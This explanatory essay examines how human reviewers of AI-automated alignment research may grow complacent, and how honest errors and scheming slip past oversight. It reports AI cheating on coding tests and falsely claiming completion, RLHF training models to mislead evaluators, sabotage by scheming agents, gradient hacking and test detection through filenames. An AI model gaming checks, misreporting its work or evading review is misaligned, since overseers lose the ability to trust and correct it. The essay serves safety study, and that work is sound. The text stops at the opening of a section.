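# Reviewer complacency in plans to automate AI alignment research

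## What is the plan to automate alignment research, and what are human reviewers for?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Several AI developers plan to have AI agents do most of this work and people check the results. One risk is reviewer complacency. After a long run of sound results, reviewers may approve a wrong one even though no agent has tried to deceive them.

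Alignment researchers ask models questions meant to catch them lying, look for signs of deceit in a network's internal activity, and attack their own systems to find failures. They also train "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw, to study how the flaw behaves. These methods are all indirect. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. The paper describes alignment research as work on stand-ins for what matters, followed by a judgement about how much the stand-ins reveal.

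### Why developers want AI to do it

The main reason to automate alignment research is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems help to build more capable ones. In the other, people use AI systems to get better at handling AI safely. If the first loop accelerates while safety work still depends on a small number of slow human researchers, they will probably run out of time, unless little work remains or developers hold back. Carlsmith wants developers to hold back, but he doubts that the world will manage a long global pause. Rodriguez describes the same time pressure on verification in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI building its own successors). Each faster round leaves less time to verify a new model before it helps to build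 the next. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, in the magazine Transformer, even says that AI companies have "effectively admitted" they will need to hand over safety work to AI.

An old objection to automating alignment research is that developers want AI to do the research because they do not know how to do it themselves, so they will train the AI on their own bad ideas and get those ideas back. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* attributes this worry to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth and calls it "garbage-in, garbage-out". Whether the objection succeeds depends a good deal on whether people can recognise good alignment research that they could not have produced, which is the reviewer's job.

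### The plan, step by step

Bowkis and colleagues model AI development as a sequence of agents, numbered from 0, each more capable than the one before. Call the current one Agent N. Its developer runs many copies of it alongside human researchers. Together they work on techniques for aligning the next model, Agent N+1, and gather evidence about whether the techniques worked. From that evidence comes an overall safety assessment, which is in essence one number:

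P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. An agent that occasionally games a test does not count as a schemer. The assessment can be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), a risk report, a set of experimental results, or one person's considered judgement.

The developer wants the risk assessment to show low risk and to be calibrated. In a calibrated assessment, the stated probabilities match the outcomes, so about 99 in 100 agents given a 99% chance of being safe should be safe. An assessment can easily show low risk without being calibrated, which is dangerous.

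If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2, and so on. Bowkis and colleagues do not set a threshold for passing, but any threshold would have to account for the length of the chain. Suppose ten assessments in a row each correctly put the chance that the new agent is safe at 98%, given that the earlier agents were safe. The chance that all ten agents are safe is then 0.98^10, or about 82%.

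No earlier agent can supply evidence about Agent 0, so people have to establish by other means that it is not scheming. After that, the hope is that each step up in capability stays small enough for Agent N to do whatever extra research Agent N+1 requires. Bowkis and colleagues add in a footnote that if Agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. A developer that follows the scheme therefore has to forecast the quality of its own future checking as well as the behaviour of its next model.

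The plan combines earlier proposals. In 2022, Jan Leike argued for a "minimum viable product" for alignment, an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up the alignment of its successors. He reasoned that people often find it easier to evaluate an idea than to come up with it. OpenAI, where Leike then worked, adopted much the same goal in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). In February 2025, Joshua Clymer argued that developers could safely "pass the buck" to AI only if the agents were more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replaced. Two months later, Carlsmith used Leike's term to mean AI labour that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

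### How the reviewer's job changes

In the early stage of automation, people still do the parts of the research that the conclusion depends on. They set the research directions and targets. Agents then build test environments, scan other models' output for misbehaviour, or try to improve a score that people have chosen. People decide whether a finding would hold outside the experiment, whether a better score means a better model or only one that has got better at the test, and whether the experiments cover enough ground. They also assemble the overall safety assessment, which Bowkis and colleagues suggest a developer might do implicitly, by surveying its research staff.

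A study published in August 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates this stage. The researchers had AI agents look for training methods that reduce common alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the starting model's performance and perfect performance. Across ten kinds of failure, the agents' methods improved safety scores without reducing the model's capabilities, and they beat ideas from experienced human researchers. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and held up in a separate audit that tests behaviour over several turns of conversation. The audit result is reassuring because a method that only improved scores on the first set of tests might well have failed it.

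Even here, the work does not divide cleanly between agents and human reviewers. For example, an agent assigned to attack a model to find its weaknesses has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to put in the write-up. Bowkis and colleagues stress that small choices like these feed into the large judgements that people think they have kept for themselves. A reviewer who reads only the write-up accepts most of those choices on trust.

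In the late stage, the agents invent the research programmes and metrics, and increasingly write the overall safety assessments. These assessments may at first resemble human ones and then gradually shift to concepts that people do not know. People are left to evaluate finished work, steer at a high level and decide where resources go. Bowkis and colleagues compare these reviewers to a funding body that evaluates the outputs of a research grant. The comparison is apt and a little worrying, because a funder typically reads the final report but does not usually repeat the experiments, and seldom learns about the analyses that the grant-holder tried and dropped.

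Carlsmith distinguishes his expert-level milestone from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound. Before hand-off, he suggests, a fully automated process could run ahead while people evaluate its output and step in only when they find a problem. The research would then not have to wait for human review. But because work would continue unless somebody objected, an observer couldn't tell a reviewer who had checked and found nothing from one who hadn't checked.

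### How far automation has gone

The laboratories' own figures from 2026 give a rough idea of how far automation has progressed, but they cover AI research and development in general and do not count alignment research separately.

On 6 September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced person several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output.

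OpenAI attaches several caveats. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The company calls its measurements preliminary and warns that the volume of code is easy to count but hard to interpret. It also used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out uncertain cases. This exclusion matters for review because a wrong result could most easily pass for a right one in those cases.

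Anthropic released comparable numbers later that month in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The headline figure was that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), though none of the work was rated fully autonomous (EconoTimes, 2026, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Well before this, in June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described human code review as the company's new bottleneck, because Claude was generating code faster than people could read it.

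The most recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses AI risk, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly to human researchers using models as assistants, and saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions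 to model training on its own.

Outsiders can verify only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Still, the accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR agree that the work looks like the early stage, with people in charge of direction and judgement, and that it is moving towards the late stage.

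### Three ways to fail

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three ways the plan could fail. In the first, people wrongly clear Agent 0, which is scheming, and it sabotages the research meant to align its successors. In the second, people and agents together find no way to align Agent N+1, but the developer would know this and could decline to deploy it. In the third, the research looks compelling and the overall safety assessment shows low risk, but both are wrong because of honest mistakes that nobody detected.

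Reviewer complacency could also make sabotage easier, but the two problems need different treatment. Carlsmith, who also examines evaluation failures before he considers scheming, argues that a schemer may withhold good research it could have done and may place flaws where it expects nobody to look, so reviewers need a higher standard of evidence when guarding against one. An honest agent doesn't hide its mistakes on purpose, so they might be expected to surface eventually, as mistakes in most sciences do. But Bowkis and colleagues think that in alignment, a mistake may surface only after the developer has relied on it to deploy an unsafe system.

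### Not seeing and not looking

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a model more honest, but the questions in the honesty test had leaked into the training data. One reviewer reads the data carefully and does not recognise the leak. Another misses it because, after approving fifty sound reports from the same agent, they no longer open the data. More time and diligence would probably help the second reviewer catch the error but do little for the first, who needs better tools, different expertise or a question that is easier to answer.

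The second reviewer is complacent. Complacency means checking less than the risk warrants because the system has seemed reliable. Checking less is not a fault in itself. For example, a reviewer can sensibly check only one in ten low-stakes results when there is good evidence that the rest are fine.

Automation bias is related to complacency, but it concerns what a reviewer accepts as a check rather than how much the reviewer looks. It means accepting a machine's answer instead of searching for evidence oneself, and it can affect even a reviewer who works hard. Someone might spend an afternoon on the agent's report, read that the agent had tested for leaked questions and found none, and count that statement as the check. Heavy workloads are likely to make both complacency and automation bias worse. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents will produce so much research that reviewers may feel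 pressed to hurry, and they cite a 2012 review of studies on automation bias in support.

In real review, the two kinds of failure make each other worse. When a reviewer cannot see an error, the result counts as another success in the agent's track record. The record then looks better than the work behind it, which gives the next reviewer a reason to look less closely.

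## Why would honest AI research contain errors that reviewers miss?

A reviewer can read every line of an agent's data and still fail to recognise a flaw in it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research will contain systematic errors of this kind, even if the agents are honest and the reviewers diligent. They suggest that AI-generated research could contain more errors after human review than comparable research by people.

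### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The argument's first premise is that alignment research relies on proxies, such as scores on honesty tests, and that someone has to judge what these proxies show about the model. Researchers who want to make models more capable have it easier, because they can usually score a model on a benchmark, change the training and score it again.

Bowkis and colleagues use Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks to explain why the judgement about proxies is hard to check. A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it correctly. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

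Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Most people would struggle to write rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but they can tell at a glance whether a picture contains one. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed, are more worrying. Bowkis and colleagues' examples include interpreting proxies, combining many results into an overall safety assessment, and choosing which lines of research to pursue.

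A second or third reviewer would often catch a random misjudgement by the first, but adding reviewers would not correct a systematic bias that they all share. If a developer also trains its agents on those reviewers' verdicts, the agents will learn the same bias and will tend to make the mistakes that the reviewers accept.

Bowkis and colleagues support this premise mainly with history. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. This shows that experts can share a mistake for decades, but not how often alignment researchers do. Their long-running disagreements are perhaps better evidence. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people have argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another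 alignment researcher, and cannot work out who is right, although both men are honest. Where the two contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and ordinary review has not settled which.

Today's agents produce flawed research. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a study by Beel and colleagues in which five of twelve AI-run experiments failed to execute properly, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. It also describes work by Luo and colleagues on hidden flaws in the methods of two AI research systems. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set of cases where guessing would score about 50%. With the files from the research process, accuracy rose to 81.5%. Reviewers could therefore have detected many of those flaws by opening the files, so the flaws better illustrate the danger of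 not checking the work than of checking it and still missing errors.

Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. This behaviour falls somewhere between honest error and scheming. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such failures are fairly easy to catch now, but they expect that to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

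### Why AI errors might be harder to spot than human ones

People make mistakes in research too, so showing that agents err is not enough. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect reviewers to have more trouble with AI errors than with human ones. The evidence for these reasons is very uneven.

Training for human approval is the explanation with the most direct support. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This tends to remove errors that raters notice and leave those they overlook. It may even encourage overlooked errors that make an answer look better. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI research is optimised more strongly for approval.

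Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on answering questions about long passages and on writing programs. Before training the programming model, they observed that people checking code wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, its programs were barely more likely to be correct, but people approved them 14.3 percentage points more often, and the approval rate for incorrect programs rose by 18.3 points.

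In one version of the experiment, the rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers on the reading task rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Their overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

The trained programming model had learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed all the tests its evaluators wrote, though nobody had instructed it to mislead anyone. Its code was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that examines a model's internal activity. It identified a model with a deliberately installed flaw almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on the models in this experiment. Tools for catching deceptive agents may therefore be of little use against honest errors.

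The conditions were far from those of a serious research review. The evaluators were mostly freelancers and students, who had three minutes per question or ten per program. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. An expert with a week and access to all the files would surely do better. The experiment makes it quite likely that training for approval hides some errors from reviewers, but gives no estimate of how many such training would hide in alignment research.

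There is also decent evidence that AI systems make the same mistakes. Copies of one agent share weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, so ten copies are much less diverse than ten human colleagues. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This rate was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models with the same developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

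Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. On average, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Earlier work had typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This comparison needs some caution because some of the correlation is built in. Each error is a forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. For example, two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

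Different AI systems still catch different mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. This is encouraging for developers that use several systems, but less so for those that run many copies of one model. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

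The claim that agents make mistakes unlike human ones is more speculative. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model being tested can see the filename, it can tell that it is in a test, and its good behaviour is then only weak evidence that it doesn't scheme. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might not think to check for it, although it would take seconds to fix. Models can also recognise a text's author from subtle clues, so they might recognise a test from features that no human reviewer would check.

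The example is plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often agents make such mistakes or how often reviewers miss them. Some evidence, however, suggests that AI errors may resemble human ones. Spiro found that the models' biases across topics resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared, with a correlation of 0.87, though this rests on only five topics. If models inherit their biases from human writing, many of their errors may look familiar to reviewers. Reviewers could still miss these errors if they had the same biases.

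AI reviewers may also be good at catching a careless file name. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One expert thought the human reviewers were "very good" and the AI ones better only at checking the code. Others also praised the AI reviewers for finding discrepancies in code. These individual comments don't measure how often AI reviewers catch errors, but they suggest that a mistake that seems strange to a person isn't necessarily hard for another system to find.

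A large volume of research tires reviewers, but it would cause problems even for someone who never tired. More papers mean more errors in total, and more possible connections between results that an overall safety assessment has to consider. Agents that invent their own metrics could make this worse. If an agent proposes a flawed measure of honesty and a thousand later experiments try to improve the score, they all inherit the flaw. The laboratories' own figures already show the growth in volume, but the damage from agent-made metrics is still a prediction.

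The most speculative reason is that aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that such arguments could use concepts foreign to human thought, or rules of thumb that an AI has learned from patterns in vast amounts of data. Reviewers could not find errors in these arguments. Nobody has an example of one to examine, and the early part of the plan may not need any. Carlsmith is interested in agents that match top human experts, and human experts should be much better able to follow those agents' work.

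### How ten sound papers can mislead

An overall safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, so they would all fail if that theory were wrong.

Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that the next model is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each paper favours safety by 2 to 1, meaning that its result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds of scheming. After ten papers, the odds are:

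1/4 × (1/2)^10 = 1/4096

This is a chance of about 0.02%.

Now suppose that all ten papers depend on one assumption, and that a 10% doubt about it remains after everyone has read them. If the assumption is true, the chance of scheming is 0.02%, as before. If it is false, the papers show nothing and the chance is still 20%. The overall chance is then:

0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2%

This is some eighty times higher than the first answer, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. More papers of the same kind would hardly help, as long as the doubt stays at 10%:

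| Number of papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming with a 10% doubt about a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.0% |

General scepticism about AI research does not solve the problem. A wary reviewer might count each paper as favouring safety by only 1.5 to 1. But a reviewer who still treats the ten papers as independent will put the chance of scheming at about 0.4%, which is far too low, and further papers would lower the estimate more. To get the right answer, the reviewer has to know that the papers share an assumption and ask how likely it is to be false.

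Ten good results out of ten don't remove the doubt, because the assumption could be false in a way that makes every experiment come out well.

Some shared assumptions are easy for a reviewer to find, such as two papers' use of the same technique for interpreting a network. Others are much less obvious. Agents inherit the biases of the reward model used to train them, which is an automatic stand-in for human ratings. Human reviewers have biases in common too. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, any two of the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent, but together those two determine the third.

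The connections can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to influence its own training (gradient hacking), every paper that assumed it could not would fail at the same time. An assessment that had treated those papers as independent evidence would be far too confident.

The figures in the calculation are illustrative, but the reasoning is ordinary probability and applies to human research as well. The studies of correlated errors give reason to think that AI-generated papers will have more in common with each other than human papers do, in ways that are harder for a reviewer to see.

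### Is alignment research like ordinary science?

Carlsmith is more optimistic because he thinks people can evaluate much of alignment research the way they evaluate other sciences. He groups research by the tools available for judging it. "Number go up" research has a clear quantitative measure, such as how well a model predicts internet text. Some alignment work is of this kind, such as trying to reduce how often a model flatters its users.

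In what he calls "normal science", people also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. These questions are fuzzy, but researchers can test their answers with further experiments and sometimes with mathematics. In conceptual research, neither is much help by the time people need to judge the work, so they can only think about it and argue. His examples include philosophy and much of our thinking about the future.

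Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, including the finding that models trained to write insecure code become misaligned more broadly, and an experiment on whether auditors can discover a model's hidden objectives. People have a fairly good record of judging similar work in physics and biology. Alignment researchers also have some advantages over biologists, because they can inspect and alter the inside of a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer. Companies have strong commercial reasons to work out how to evaluate AI work in other fields, and their solutions might carry over to alignment.

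Ordinary reviewers also miss errors, though. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in 2,500 published papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Over a third of the flagged mistakes concerned the text or cross-references, and many of these probably didn't affect the conclusions. But more than half concerned mathematics or formulas, which should be among the easier things to check. AI research has still progressed rapidly, so a field can evidently do well even when its reviewers miss many small errors.

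Repeating an experiment can also fail to expose an error. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay had found two conflicting figures, roughly 1 millisecond and 10 milliseconds, for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters after their release. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both, but the reader thought one figure rested on a mistaken assumption and did not measure reabsorption at all. Noticing this takes conceptual thought, even in a thoroughly empirical science.

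Carlsmith replied that once someone suggests the explanation, researchers can probably test it, so he would still count this as normal science. The reader answered that someone has to suggest it first. When an AI system points out a missing idea, a person can usually check whether it is right, but they have no way to confirm a report that nothing is missing. Litvak's experiment fits this worry, since the errors that every AI reviewer missed were all omissions. But AI agents will also overlook things in biology, so this difficulty alone doesn't show that alignment research is harder to evaluate than other science.

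Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment differs crucially from other sciences in what happens after reviewers make a mistake. Individual scientists often judge badly, but science progresses because people build on one another's hypotheses, discover which ones fail and revise them. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are fairly easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment, trial and error is unsafe because a mistake that surfaces only after deployment could be catastrophic. Carlsmith accepts much of this, noting that researchers can retry a failed capabilities experiment but may not get another chance after a critical flaw in a safety case.

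This is a strong answer for the final decision to deploy, but it applies less well to the research that comes before. Researchers can safely make and correct many mistakes on models that are too weak to do serious harm. If a new method for training honesty doesn't work, further experiments on current models may well reveal the failure. Bowkis and colleagues agree that researchers can test alignment techniques reliably on weaker-than-human models, but they worry that the techniques may stop working on stronger ones.

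How much trial and error can achieve therefore depends on how alignment fails as models improve. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, and dangerous behaviour first appears in a mild form, developers will have chances to notice and correct their mistakes. They will have far fewer if all the earlier research was based on the assumption that models could not do something, and a new model suddenly can. Neither Bowkis and colleagues nor Carlsmith can show which to expect.

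The two sides disagree less about the final risk assessment than it first appears. Carlsmith says a safety case is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Combining ten sound papers in this way can produce an estimate eighty times too low. His reply is therefore convincing for many individual experiments, but much less reassuring about the conclusion a developer draws from them.

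Carlsmith hopes that developers can build expert-level research agents without major conceptual advances, then use them to improve the evaluation of conceptual work. For instance, the agents could run many experiments on ways for AI to help people judge difficult questions. These experiments would be most informative on questions with known answers. People would still have to decide whether a method that works on those questions also works on questions whose answers nobody knows, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that this can't be measured directly.

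## How does a run of good results turn checking into rubber-stamping?

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, claims that people tend to disengage when they watch a competent automated process, and that "double-checking decays" once the first few rounds of output check out. Lermen expects this to be worse in AI research than in older kinds of automation, because the work is hard to spot-check. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post, similarly warns that handing research over to AI might seem fine at first, and that people could easily get complacent.

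Lermen makes the claim in one paragraph of a position paper and gives no data on people reviewing research, relying instead on a 2010 review of experiments with older automation. The claim's credibility depends on what such experiments found and on whether watching a machine is similar enough to reading a scientific report.

### Evidence from a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain complacency mainly in terms of attention. They found that it occurs when people have several things to do at once, so that manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A busy person has to neglect something, and an automated task that seems to be going well is an obvious choice. On this account, complacency can come from many small decisions to look elsewhere, even in people who aren't lazy.

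Parasuraman and Manzey think automation bias depends on similar processes. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

According to the review, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects experts, whether they work alone or in teams, and training and instructions do not prevent it. These findings give little reason to think it would be enough to hire experienced reviewers, tell them to be careful and have them work in pairs, which is probably where a developer that wanted better checking would start.

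In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

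After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine kept changing. But when participants only had to monitor the systems, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

This fits the attention account well. People could easily see the failures when monitoring was their only job, so those with other tasks probably missed them because they were not looking. The experiment also suggests that a steady record may be more dangerous than a patchy one, because an agent that made an obvious blunder every week might keep its reviewers more alert than one that seldom did.

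Reviewing research differs from the simulator task in several ways. In the simulator, anyone who looked at the right moment could usually see the failure, but a reviewer can study a flawed experiment at length and still miss the flaw. The simulation lasted two hours, while an agent builds its track record over weeks or months. Reviewers can also put their other work aside, which should help, because people with a single task in the simulator did not become complacent. However, a reviewer with fifty reports to approve must still divide their attention among them, even if reviewing is their whole job.

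The experiment therefore makes it plausible that checking decays and shows that it can decay quickly, but it doesn't measure how quickly this would happen in research review. Experiments with people checking language models come closer. A direct test would measure what share of errors alignment researchers catch before and after a long run of sound reports. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a simpler version, in which safety researchers would receive faulty outputs without knowing it. Its author has since decided that the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

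### How worse checking makes the record look better

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports and 50 of them are flawed, a true error rate of 5%. Reviewers who catch 80% of the flawed reports find 40. If they never reject a sound report, the agent's track record shows 40 errors in 1,000 reports, or 4%.

Now suppose the reviewers start to skim, and their catch rate falls to 20%. They find only 10 flaws, and the recorded error rate is 1%. The agent's work is no better, but it looks four times as reliable. The reviewers have approved 40 flawed reports instead of 10.

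The general rule is:

apparent error rate = true error rate × catch rate

| Catch rate | Flaws found | Apparent error rate | Flawed reports approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 4% | 10 |
| 40% | 20 | 2% | 30 |
| 20% | 10 | 1% | 40 |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 50 |

The bottom row is pure rubber-stamping, and it produces a perfect record.

Reviewers who knew what share of flaws they caught could correct for the ones they missed. If they found flaws in 1% of the work and knew they caught only 20% of flaws, they could divide 1% by 20% to get the true error rate of 5%. But reviewers who have slowly begun to skim may not realise it. If they still think they catch 80% of flaws, they will estimate the true error rate at 1.25%.

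The catch rate can fall because a team checks fewer reports or because it checks each one less carefully. If a team checked only 250 of 1,000 reports, but as carefully as before, it would find about 10 flaws. Dividing by 250 still gives 4%. The estimate goes wrong only if somebody divides by all 1,000, counting the unopened reports as successes. Good record-keeping can prevent that mistake, but it cannot do much about a team that opens every report and gives each one less thought, because the log will list 1,000 completed checks.

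### The reviewer's choice

A flattering record matters because reviewers use it to decide how much to check. Suppose that a proper check takes 4 hours and catches 80% of flaws, and that each missed flaw later costs 200 hours of wasted work. If the reviewer believes that a fraction p of reports are flawed, the expected saving from checking one report is:

p × 0.8 × 200 = 160p hours

Checking pays if this is more than 4 hours, which means that p must be above 2.5%.

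At the true error rate of 5%, a check takes 4 hours and saves 8 on average, so the reviewer should check everything. But a reviewer who believes the rate is 1.25% expects each check to save only 2 hours, and will reasonably stop checking. No more flaws turn up once the checks stop, so the record keeps improving.

Psychologists and engineers have described a similar trade-off. In a 2012 conference paper discussed in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones describes operators who weigh the lower workload from less monitoring against the risk that the automation will fail. An operator can weigh the two sensibly and still go wrong by underestimating the risk.

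### How the slide starts

If reviewers begin with a catch rate of 80%, they see an apparent error rate of 4%. This is above the 2.5% threshold, so on average they should keep checking. The slide into rubber-stamping can begin only after the apparent rate falls, and luck may be enough to lower it.

If 4% of the agent's reports are flawed, a reviewer who judges it by its last 50 reports will find two flaws on average. The chance of finding none is 0.96^50, or about 13%, and the chance of finding at most one is about 40%. One flaw in 50 reports is an apparent rate of 2%, so a reviewer who trusts that figure will conclude that checking is no longer worth the effort. If ten such reviewers each judged a separate batch of 50 reports, about four would stop checking because of chance alone.

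An unlucky run has the opposite effect, but the two do not cancel out. A reviewer who finds five flaws in 50 reports will keep checking, and later reports will bring their estimate back towards the truth, but one who stops checking after a lucky run gets no further evidence to correct theirs.

People sometimes need far less reassurance than 50 reports to become complacent. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in May 2015. Earlier that day, a team of track workers had walked back from their work site without incident while trains were running, and they assumed they could safely do the same after lunch. All of them later agreed complacency had played a part.

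Harder material can also lead to rubber-stamping, even if every reviewer stays diligent. Suppose the agent moves on to subtler experiments and the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%. If 50 of 1,000 reports are still flawed, reviewers now find 20 of them, and the apparent error rate drops to 2%. The agent seems to have improved, but reviewers are missing more flaws because the work is harder to check. They would also find 20 if the number of flawed reports doubled to 100 and they caught only 20% of them.

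In this case, reviewers may be right to give up the check. If it catches only 40% of flaws and the true error rate is 5%, it saves an expected 0.05 × 0.4 × 200 = 4 hours, exactly as long as it takes. Their mistake is to conclude that the agent needs less checking rather than a better check, so nobody looks for the errors that reviewers couldn't see.

The economics paper *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models someone who uses records of past violations to decide when and how hard to monitor. Each decision also affects what data the monitor will have next time. Conditions change over time, and the monitor cannot observe the changes directly. In the model, short-sighted monitoring makes the historical data completely worthless.

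Che and colleagues are partly interested in deterrence, which doesn't apply to an honest agent that makes accidental mistakes, but the learning problem is much the same. AI agents also change with each new model and kind of task, so even a record that was once accurate would become a poor guide.

False alarms could also make reviewers less careful. Lermen worries that they will make people complacent about tools for detecting scheming, and the same could happen with tools for detecting ordinary flaws. In the earlier batch of 1,000 reports, 50 of them flawed, an automatic checker that flags 80% of flawed reports and 10% of sound ones would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A reviewer who investigated every alarm would find nothing wrong about 70% of the time, and might well start to dismiss them. That would be a bad mistake, because a flagged report would have about a 30% chance of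 being flawed, twelve times the threshold calculated earlier for a worthwhile check.

### More research than anyone can read

So far, the reviewer has had enough time to check every report. Lermen argues that automated research will make this impossible.

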